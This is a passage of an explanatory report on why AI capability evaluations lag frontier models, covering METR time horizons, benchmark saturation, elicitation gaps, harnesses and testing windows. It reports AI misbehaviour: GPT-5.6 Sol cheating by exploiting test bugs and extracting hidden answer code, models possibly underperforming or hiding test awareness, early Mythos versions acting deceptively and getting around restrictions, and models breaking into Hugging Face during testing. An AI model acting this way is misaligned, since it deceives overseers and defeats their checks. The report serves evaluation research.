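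Repeating runs is the easiest part of an evaluation to scale up, but runs of the same model on the same task are correlated, so each adds less information than an independent run would. Fithian calculates that if the runs in METR's data were independent, a model would pass all its attempts or fail all of them for about 60% of model-task pairs. The actual share is 83%. When *k* runs have a correlation of *ρ* with each other, they carry about as much information as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At an illustrative correlation of 0.5, eight runs carry less information than two independent ones. A more precise estimate therefore requires more tasks, and someone has to write each one and collect human completion times for it.

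### Checking and scoring

Longer runs also take longer to check for cheating, because their transcripts are longer. At one hour per transcript, ten reviewers would need a 40-hour week to check 400 transcripts.

A program can score a finished task in seconds, but only if the builder designed the task for automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, in a passage Witkin quotes, that automatic scoring restricts the form of the answers and tends to make tasks less open-ended. A suite that can be scored quickly will therefore contain little work that calls for judgment. Grading such work by hand, as METR's staff did with the AI-written evaluations, takes longer as the work gets bigger.

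Even a numerical score may need careful checking. METR had six models try to speed up an already highly optimized program for training a small language model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also seemed to improve the program, but The Decoder reports that their gains were random noise.

Few organizations have the staff for this work. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR as a 30-person nonprofit that gets free computing credits from the major AI companies and most of its funding from private philanthropies. The credits reduce the cost of runs, but METR still has to find people to write tasks and read transcripts. METR warns on its public tracker that, because its capacity is limited, it may publish measurements some time after a model's release and may skip some releases.

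### METR's suite in 2026

METR doubled its stock of long tasks in January 2026, and a new model outgrew them within weeks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original time horizons had taken contractors eight hours or less. This had become a problem by the time METR measured Claude Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes with an upper limit of more than 20 hours, and attributed that high limit to limited data. The January expansion increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR reported significantly tighter intervals for the newest models.

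Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower end, a gap equal to about 15 months of progress if time horizons double every four months. The lower end was close to the estimate for Opus 4.5, and the upper end was more than twice as long as the longest task in the suite.

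Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, writes that the measurement has no firm upper limit because the model succeeded on some of the hardest tasks in the suite. He also quotes METR's David Rein, who called it "extremely noisy".

On 14 January, Cotra, who works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best horizon at the end of 2026. By early March she considered that much too conservative. AI agents had meanwhile produced an imperfect web browser and an imperfect C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra also warned that METR's evaluation team might struggle to create similar software tasks hard enough for future models.

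On 8 May METR added the next strong model, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considered the suite unreliable above that level. According to Fithian, the original plot ended there. In June METR published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but did not consider them robust. It released its update with longer tasks on 20 November.

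The suite therefore provided no reliable measurement of the strongest models for 196 days, or nearly six and a half months. If the interval for Opus 4.6 is considered already too wide to be useful, the gap began in February and lasted about nine months. If horizons double every four months, they grow threefold over the shorter period and almost fivefold over the longer one.

Suppose a rule had a threshold of 32 hours. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours and the trend continued from there, the best models reached the threshold around the end of July. A developer relying on METR's published readings would have had to wait almost four more months for a test suite that could detect this. But the interval for Opus 4.6 also included 32 hours. If its true horizon was that long, it reached the threshold in February, and the wait was nine months. The developer could have run other tests in the meantime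 or treated the upper end of the interval as a warning, but could not have determined from the estimates alone when the threshold was crossed.

The November update narrowed the gap, but METR still lacks the kind of measurement it had for weaker models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, eleven weeks before the update. A 40-hour week is two and a half times the 16 hours reported for Mythos, but that ratio does not measure the progress between the two models, because 16 hours was a minimum and the tasks have changed.

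METR estimated that the added tasks take people far longer, according to Newsroom America. Using estimates let METR add them without spending a year timing people on week-long projects, but it also makes the new horizons depend more on METR's judgment of how long such work takes. The title of the update by Kinniment and colleagues describes the relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure".

In October, before the update appeared, Fithian wrote that it would be difficult to extend the suite beyond its 30-hour limit, and pointed out a risk in doing so. Longer tasks might not get steadily harder for AI as the time they take humans increases, just as tasks of 2 to 30 minutes do not. If tasks of 40 and 160 hours were almost equally hard for models, perhaps because the longer ones contain more routine work, a slight improvement could move a model from a 40-hour horizon to a 160-hour one, and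 the chart would show this as eight months of progress. If difficulty instead rose steeply, a large improvement would barely move the horizon.

The re-analysis's curves nearly match METR's for the strongest models and differ mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without converting difficulty into human time. Once rescaled, these scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly. METR's old chart is therefore good evidence about which models were stronger.

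### Saturation and faulty test items

METR's trouble with Opus 4.6 is a mild case of saturation. A test loses precision well before models reach a perfect score. With *n* tasks of similar length, one independent result per task and a success rate of *p*, the standard error of the horizon's natural logarithm is roughly

1 / (β √(n p (1 − p)))

The term *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at *p* = 50% and shrinks toward zero as the model approaches a perfect score. The table is calculated with 31 tasks, the number in METR's January suite that are at least eight hours long, and with *β* = 1.

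| Success rate on the 31 tasks | Typical error in the horizon | Equivalent progress at 4 months a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 times | 2 months |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 3.5 months |
| 95% | 2.3 times | 5 months |
| 99% | 6 times | 10 months |

A tester would need about 163 tasks to measure a model that succeeds 95% of the time as precisely as 31 tasks of the same length measure one that succeeds 50% of the time. Building harder tasks is usually cheaper than building that many more easy ones, but the new tasks have to be hard enough that models don't soon outgrow them.

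FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days, seemed likely to last as a test. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reported that the best score rose from about 10% to about 25% over the first ten months of 2025. Meanwhile, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had added a harder group of problems called Tier 4. The best model scored about 5% on it in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, then solved the one problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated fourteen months after its launch.

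Zero Energy lasted even less time. Engadget reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The test took five months to build. It could separate GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors but showed little about how far apart the two successors were. AISI believes the models can probably do more than these results show. A test that goes from no successes to only successes between two models can still show that a threshold has been crossed, but it gives no advance warning because no model scores in the middle.

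Faulty items make high scores still harder to interpret. On a test of 100 problems, five might have answer keys that reject correct answers. A model that solves half of the other 95 would fail 47 or 48 of them plus the five faulty ones, so faulty items would cause only about a tenth of its failures. A later model that solves 95% of the sound problems would fail about five of them plus the five faulty ones, so faulty items would cause about half of its failures. A perfect model would score 95%, so no model could reach a developer's threshold of 96% by answering correctly.

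In June 2026, Epoch AI published a correction of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. An error in a problem does not necessarily mean that its official answer was wrong, so earlier scores were not off by 42%. But the correction made scores from before and after June hard to compare unless somebody reran the older models. METR had the same difficulty when it changed its task suite in January, and it attributed the resulting changes in its estimates mainly to the different tasks and random noise between runs.

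In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark in which models fix bugs in real software. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the audit covered the 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of these had test cases that reject correct solutions. That is roughly 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A capable model that had never seen the problems could therefore lose up to 16 percentage points because its correct solutions were rejected, which would delay the recognition of its ability.

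The audit also found that some of the problems were in frontier models' training data. A model that has memorized the original programmer's fix can reproduce it and pass even a faulty test case, so its score may overstate its skill at unfamiliar bugs. Near the top of such a benchmark, a gain of a few points might come from either better programming or better recall. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Epoch AI did not rate it "Flawed" until September, more than six months later.

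### Would a stricter success rate help?

When Mythos reached the top of METR's chart, the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that it had "broken" the graph. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied by blaming METR's choice of a 50% success rate, which he called arbitrary. He argued that the existing tasks would leave plenty of room to measure further progress if METR required 80% success, and even more if it required 95%.

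The logistic curve supports him on this point. The horizon at a success rate of *p* equals the 50% horizon multiplied by ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^(1/*β*). With *β* = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours and a 95% horizon of about 51 minutes, both well within the range of METR's suite. At the recent pace, the 80% horizon would take eight months, or two doublings, to reach 16 hours, and the 95% horizon would take 17 months.

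METR has tasks both shorter and longer than the 80% horizons, so it can estimate them without guessing the shape of the curve beyond its longest tasks. This helps only if the curve for each model has its own slope. METR got its best predictions with one slope for all models, which makes every 80% horizon the same fraction of the model's 50% horizon. Switching from 50% to 80% horizons then leaves the relative uncertainty unchanged.

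Separate slopes can produce odd horizons at strict success thresholds. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder. The two horizons imply a *β* of about 0.6 and a 95% horizon of just under two minutes. Such a short 95% horizon depends on occasional failures at easy tasks, and faulty tasks cause some of those failures. If one task in twenty rejected correct answers, even a perfect model would succeed only 95% of the time at any task length.

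The strict horizons are also mainly a measure of reliability, which is Marcus's main concern and matters to a company deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised. Data from real work support his caution, since OpenAI put its agents' unaided success at only 35% in October on research tasks of four to eight hours. For a dangerous ability, though, even a 50% success rate may be too strict a standard. An attacker who can tell whether an attempt worked may try again, and four independent attempts at even odds give a 94% chance of at least one success. Real attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the gain would usually be smaller. Still, a developer who waited for the 80% horizon to reach its threshold could be eight months late if the risk began when the 50% horizon reached it.

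Some outgrown tests leave no room to measure further progress, even at a higher required success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts on Zero Energy imply a success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence. To establish a rate of at least 95%, AISI would need 59 successes in a row, which would cost about $10,000 at the median price per run. Establishing a rate of at least 99% would take 299 successes in a row and cost about $50,000.

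## Abilities that a test fails to show

A model may fail a task it could do with better tools, more time or clearer instructions. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a tester measured and the best score anyone could get from the same model within a stated budget of staff time, computing and access. The definition includes a budget because a year of further training will usually raise the score more than an afternoon of rewriting prompts. Testers know only the best score found so far, so any figure they give for the gap is a minimum.

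If time horizons double every *D* months and better elicitation would multiply every model's horizon by *g*, a tester without it sees each milestone *D* × log₂(*g*) months late. With a doubling time of four months, the delay is four months for a factor of two and more than nine months for a factor of five.

A test can fail to show a model's abilities for four main reasons: the prompts or tools are weak, the model has too little computing power during the test, it lacks fine-tuning, or it behaves differently because it recognizes that it is being tested.

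### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends partly on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, which puzzled its developer, OpenAI. The company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model therefore had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

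OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which summarizes a long conversation so the model can continue from the summary. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex. It published the higher score on 29 July. METR had published an evaluation of the final version on 26 June, so the model had been finished for at least 33 days.

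OpenAI has an obvious interest in high scores, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, later found that the harness had a large effect on scores too. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses on the benchmark's semi-private games. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. "Reasoning effort" is a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

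| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost, to the nearest $1,000 | Adapter cost, to the nearest $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

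The Adapter's best score is 37.2 percentage points higher than the Standard harness's and cost less to achieve, so a bigger budget doesn't explain the gap. Even with reasoning effort set to none, the Adapter scored 34 points higher than the Standard harness did at maximum effort.

The date of a milestone depends on how the milestone is defined. Suppose it is a score of 90%. If the score is meant to show what people can do with the product, Astra had reached the milestone by 3 September, when OpenAI began releasing the model, because the Adapter relies on features that OpenAI built for its customers. A tester with only the Standard harness would have missed this and waited for a later model. If the score is meant to show that a model can solve the games through a minimal interface common to all developers, Astra had not reached 90%. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the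 games this way, and it now reports both results.

The 99.9% figure is better for judging when a model gained an ability that might call for precautions, because the Adapter supplies no knowledge of the games and only lets the model keep its earlier thinking. ARC Prize's claim that Astra matched human efficiency also rests on an Adapter run, in which the model used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

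The Standard harness is still the right one for measuring progress between models. News coverage widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a rise of 92 points, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the rise was 55 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's launch coverage made the 92-point comparison without a caveat. Sol's 38.3% with OpenAI's settings isn't a fair baseline either, because OpenAI measured it on the public games.

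### Too little computing during the test

Testers usually cap an agent's steps, time, spending or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). A cap makes a test affordable, and for a long time it made little difference to the result. According to UK AISI, many models used to stop improving early because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. Since November 2025, the institute has found that recent models can make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger on computer security tasks.

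UK AISI describes capability as a curve showing how performance changes with the computing used in a test. Its researchers raised the token budget step by step and recorded changes in success rate, reliability and the hardest task solved. They also compared using the budget for one long run, which lets an agent keep working, with dividing it among several parallel runs, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds. The Decoder reports that larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25% across seven benchmarks, and that newer models gained the most.

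Models need more tokens for tasks that take human experts longer, so a fixed token cap can be mistaken for a limit on ability. If token use grows in proportion to the expert's time and the cap is just enough for eight-hour tasks, a 32-hour task needs four times as many tokens, and every model will run out before finishing it.

Because newer models gain more from large budgets, a fixed cap can also hide some of the progress between models. Suppose true time horizons grow eightfold in a year, while the ratio of true to measured horizons rises from 1.5 to 3. Measured horizons then grow only fourfold, and the doubling time appears to be six months instead of four.

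### Missing fine-tuning, and what reasoning models changed

In 2023, Tom Davidson and three co-authors argued that some methods could significantly improve AI capabilities without expensive retraining. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites that work in warning that testers who leave out such methods may wrongly conclude that a model cannot do a task.

Developers later built one of these gains into training by using reinforcement learning to teach models to work through a problem at length before answering. Users had previously tried to get this behavior with prompts. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, came out in December 2024. According to Lee, it could do 40-minute tasks, compared with four-minute tasks for GPT-4. The two models differed in other ways too, so the tenfold increase doesn't measure the effect of reasoning alone.

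This training presumably closed part of the old gap, but it also made scores depend more on how much thinking the tester pays for. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the rapid growth since 2024 will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets. On that view, some of the growth came from a method that developers had barely used before. Time horizons alone can't show how much of that growth was new skill and how much was ability that earlier training had left unused.

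Fine-tuning also makes it harder to compare developers. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of METR's one-to-four-hour tasks were security competitions and machine-learning engineering, and that OpenAI had explicitly targeted these skills in its Codex models. Another developer's model might score poorly today but much better after a modest amount of fine-tuning on similar tasks. The developer could do this training, and so could anyone else if the model were free to download.

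### Models that recognize a test

A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. METR's February 2026 progress report warns that capable models may "moderate their performance" on evaluations. The error is hard to correct because the result looks like an ordinary failure to the tester.

Testers look for signs that a model is strategically underperforming in the reasoning it writes before it answers. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be doing this. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident that the measurements weren't misleading.

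For newer models, written reasoning that never mentions a test is weaker evidence that the model didn't recognize one. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. The newer model may have recognized fewer tests, or it may have recognized them without writing that down. METR saw substantial awareness of the test environment in its own runs. It credits OpenAI for not training on the written reasoning, since such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. None of these findings shows how much, if at all, recognizing a test lowered a model's score.

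### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating makes scores ambiguous in another way. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

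| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 18 months of progress if horizons double every four months. If a rule had a threshold of 32 hours, the model would be below it under METR's usual method and above it under the other two.

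The treatments differ in what they assume would have happened without cheating. For one task, let *s* be the number of honest successes, *f* the honest failures and *c* the cheating runs. If a share *q* of the cheating runs would have succeeded honestly, the model's honest success rate is

p = (s + qc) / (s + f + c)

Counting cheating runs as failures assumes that the model could have solved none of those tasks honestly (*q* = 0), and counting them as successes assumes that it could have solved all of them (*q* = 1). Discarding them assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the honest runs, and gives a success rate of *s*/(*s* + *f*).

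Suppose a model attempts a long task eight times, with two honest successes, two honest failures and four cheating runs. Its success rate is 25% if the tester counts the cheating runs as failures, 75% if they count as successes and 50% if they are discarded. If the model cheats in all eight runs, discarding them leaves no data to calculate a rate. METR lost all its data for several informative long tasks this way, which helps explain why the upper end of its interval exceeds five years of full-time work. The suite had few long tasks to begin with. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

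METR's usual rule makes sense for judging whether the model can be trusted to do a job as instructed. It works less well for measuring what the model can do, because cheating on a task isn't evidence that the model couldn't solve it honestly. Counting every cheating run as a success can overstate the model's ability, since finding the expected answer shows little about the skill the task was meant to test. Testers could estimate *q* by fixing the bugs, clarifying the rules and running the tasks again. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions affect how often models cheat, so these changes might produce more honest runs, but the result would arrive later.

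METR considered none of the three numbers robust, but still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. The trend is reasonable evidence about a typical new model but a poor way to detect a sudden jump, because relying on it means assuming that jumps are unlikely.

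### Can any test show that a model lacks an ability?

Some people argue that no practical test can set an upper bound on what a model can do. Their starting premise is hard to dispute. A model that passes a test without cheating has shown that it has the ability, whereas a failure shows only that one attempt with one setup did not work.

A model's failures put an upper bound on its ability only if the tester can show that no untried setup would do better. Prompts, tools, amounts of compute and fine-tuning can be combined in endless ways, and some useful methods don't exist yet. Trying more setups takes time, and developers soon replace the model. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra ten weeks after METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Few researchers will spend years studying a superseded model, so much of what it could do may never be discovered.

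No test finished this year can show everything a model could ever do, because it can't rule out what a strong team might achieve with the model after four years of work. But most safety decisions concern what particular people with limited resources could do over a limited period, and far fewer setups are relevant to those decisions.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains when testers can claim this narrower kind of bound. If the danger comes from outsiders misusing the model, the testers need more labor and skill than those outsiders. A hundred full-time contractors can plausibly stand in for a few lone attackers. The developer also has to keep the model secure on its own servers and repeat the tests as published methods improve. The comparison fails once anyone can download the model, because no test team can represent the whole research community.

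The conditions are stricter if the model itself might do worse in tests than in use. The developer has to list the plausible reasons, such as reluctance to do harmful tasks, and show that training removes each one or that it is unlikely to matter. Fine-tuning on the dangerous task can help, but only under three conditions:

- The model underperforms on the training tasks if it would do so on the test.
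- The training signal rewards better performance.
- Training actually removes the problem, and the improvement carries over to the test.

These conditions may not hold. Demonstrations by skilled people are expensive, and a model trained to imitate people may do worse than it would with its own methods. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, for example, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did. Redwood Research suggests testing the elicitation method by deliberately making a model underperform and seeing whether the method restores its known ability. Success is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about abilities that nobody has yet brought out.

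Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly distinguish between people misusing a model and a model acting on its own. They accept that testers may be able to justify an upper limit on misuse if testers can fine-tune the model and use a version without safety training, while the public has only monitored access. For a model acting on its own, testers would have to get close to the "true limit" of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way for testers to show that they have.

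Another reply to the upper-bound argument is that developers have already done most of the easy elicitation during training. After heavy reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, an outside tester is unlikely to find large improvements with little effort on the same kinds of task and with the same thinking budget. For tasks where success is harder to check, a cautious tester could assume that better elicitation would raise the model's performance to the level it reaches on the trained tasks.

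The ARC-AGI-3 results partly support this view, since OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by restoring the conditions under which it had trained the model. The view is less convincing for work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November tests. The models may lack the skill, or the tests may have failed to elicit it. If they lack it, the cautious assumption that they have it would probably overrate them.

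A test could underrate a model's abilities, because training brings out only what the model can do within the thinking budget the developer used. UK AISI's results with token budgets 10 to 50 times larger suggest that a user willing to pay for much longer runs may get more out of the model. A tester can add a margin to the score to allow for this, but that margin is itself an estimate of the elicitation gap, the difference between what the test shows and what the model can do.

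## The gap between training a model and outside testing

Testers can only elicit abilities from a model they can run. A developer's staff have to wait until training produces something worth testing, and outside testers then have to wait until the developer gives them access.

### Training runs as slow experiments

Epoch AI estimates that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, based on 38 models that were each among the five largest by training compute when published. It argues that runs longer than about nine months are inefficient and expects frontier runs to reach that limit around May 2027. If training times keep growing at that rate until then, a frontier run in late 2026 would take about seven months. This figure is rough, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for reaching the limit extends from August 2025 to September 2029.

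The argument for a limit goes back to Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run*. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier allows a longer run, but commits the developer to older chips and training methods. If what a dollar buys improves at a continuous rate of *g* a year, a run of *L* years delivers useful computing in proportion to

L × e^(−gL)

This is largest at *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold a year for the same price, so *g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4, and the best length is 8.6 months. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length would fall below six months. Faster progress would therefore shorten the wait, but the finished model would be just as far out of date, because chips and methods together always improve by a factor of *e*, about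 2.7, during a run of the best length.

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* argues that two of this model's assumptions are false and that data on past runs do not support its account of researchers' decisions. Past run lengths do fit all but the shortest of the proposed limits, so nine months is a plausible ceiling even if developers don't choose run lengths as the model describes.

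If each training run takes seven months, a developer that trains one full-scale model at a time finishes fewer than two a year. Successive models usually differ in size, data and methods at once, so when a new model does surprisingly well, the developer can't tell which change was responsible. Repeating the run with a single change could identify the cause, but if time horizons double every four months, the best models' horizons would more than triple before the repeat finished.

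Repeating a training run is also expensive. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, and Epoch AI finds that the computing used for frontier training grows about fivefold a year. Repeating last year's largest run would therefore take about a fifth of the computing used for this year's, but by the time researchers can afford the repeat, its results are going out of date. Smaller runs cost less, but researchers can't use them to explain a jump in capability that appears only at full scale.

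Some abilities also can't be tested until post-training. In Bova and colleagues' terms, a test of whether a model can break into a network has a sensitivity close to zero before then. Testing checkpoints can give an earlier warning, though often a general one.

### A timeline for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that early signs during training suggested the model would have very strong general abilities. Anthropic's testing later showed that it could independently find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The table combines dates from the card with dates from METR.

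| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Unknown | Pretraining begins |
| Unknown | Anthropic sees early signs of very strong general abilities |
| By 24 February 2026, exact date unknown | Anthropic spends 24 hours checking whether an early version might damage its internal systems |
| 24 February | Anthropic makes the first early version available for internal use |
| March, exact days unknown | METR tests an early version |
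| Unknown | Training of the final version ends |
| 7 April | Anthropic publishes the system card and describes limited access for partners |
| 8 May | METR adds the model to its public chart |

The public learned of the model's abilities 42 days after internal use began, and had to wait 73 days for METR's time horizon. If horizons double every four months, they grow about 1.5-fold in 73 days. The recognition lag for any particular ability could be longer or shorter than these intervals, because the ability may have appeared months before 24 February, or only in training after that date.

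According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR had only limited time to test the model in March. Its estimate of at least 16 hours had a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR published the estimate 38 to 68 days after the test, depending on the test's date in March.

The online profile *METR* summarizes some of the evaluator's other findings, which came out sooner, in the system card. The model rediscovered four of five key insights from an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to develop, test and implement the insights the model found. It also reported that the model judged the quality of ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions.

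Dates for the end of training are scarce, so there is no good general estimate of the time from then to release. METR's November report on Anthropic gives a few lower bounds. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October. The first had been finished for at least 97 days when METR's report came out on 5 November. Anthropic may never release these models, so the wait may not be typical. The finishing dates are too close together for consecutive seven-month runs, so Anthropic must have overlapped the runs or trained some of the models for much less time.

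### What outsiders miss during internal deployment

A tester who receives only the final version of a model doesn't see what earlier versions did. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's statement that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. Anthropic considers the final version greatly improved but does not claim that reckless and deceptive behavior has disappeared. Incidents involving earlier versions can also reveal abilities that a test of the final version may miss. If an early version gets around a restriction, later training may make the model less inclined to do so without removing the ability.

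Outsiders also lack the developer's experience of using the model at work. Employees can spend weeks using it on unfinished problems and with internal tools, and notice when it completes something its predecessor couldn't. Outsiders usually get only a summary of this evidence, which may be about an older model. Anthropic's risk report for February 2026 discussed no model more capable than Opus 4.6, although staff began using Mythos Preview that month.

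METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined the part of that report about AI doing AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the sample size and wording of a staff survey, and thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR notes that neither the report nor the review applies to Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic's staff had already had access to for 73 days when METR published the review on 8 May.

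Some outsiders learn about a model's abilities before its release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups, including government organizations, to test for risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. A government may therefore know about an ability weeks before the public does.

### Short testing windows

Some outside testers told Axios that developers now give them days instead of weeks to test a model before its release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Researchers often share a single access point with other testers, and its usage limits prevent large or thorough evaluations.

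Suppose an access point allows 20 runs at once. The table shows how many runs a team can finish if it has sole access and if it shares the capacity equally with three other teams.

| Testing window | 15-hour runs, one team | 15-hour runs, each of four teams | One-week runs, one team | One-week runs, each of four teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 160 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 days | 440 | 110 | 40 | 10 |
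| 28 days | 880 | 220 | 80 | 20 |

If an evaluation needs 400 runs of 15 hours each, one team could finish in two weeks, with little time left to fix mistakes. Four teams sharing access couldn't finish even in four weeks. A team with five days would have to drop the week-long tasks, which are the ones most likely to show that a strong model has crossed a high threshold.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers get short windows and limited access because companies share unreleased models voluntarily. Testers therefore "have to stay on their good side." An evaluator who criticizes a developer harshly or insists on more time may worry about losing access to the next model. Chan gave no example of a company punishing a tester this way.

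Money also limits outside testing. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client had asked for a harder security benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so fifty would cost $2.5 million to $5 million, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. When he raised the problem with a frontier developer, the developer replied that its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet.

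Axios quotes no developer on why testing windows are short, but Anthropic has explained why it redacted much of METR's November report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their own AI research. Those concerns weigh less against giving testers more time under a confidentiality agreement. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic show that a developer can allow long access, although METR wasn't holding up a release. A longer window before release delays the developer's model while its rivals keep releasing theirs.

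### Is release still the right deadline?

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks outside testing should begin during training. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post that Axios quotes. He argued that a capable model with aims its developer did not intend would already do damage during training or internal tests. Apollo would presumably benefit from earlier access, but independent evidence supports his view. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos Preview before wide internal use reflects the same concern.

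METR tested Mythos Preview in March, 7 to 37 days before the limited release but 5 to 35 days after internal use began. Whether that was early enough depends on when the danger starts. If it starts during training, even Anthropic's own check may have come too late.

Hobbhahn's argument is less convincing for misuse by people. Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview largely because attackers could have used its cyber skills. A test for that danger can still be in time if it finishes before release. Chan thinks earlier testing, tighter isolation and monitoring would all help with models that act on their own, but doubts that any of them would reliably contain a system much smarter than its testers.

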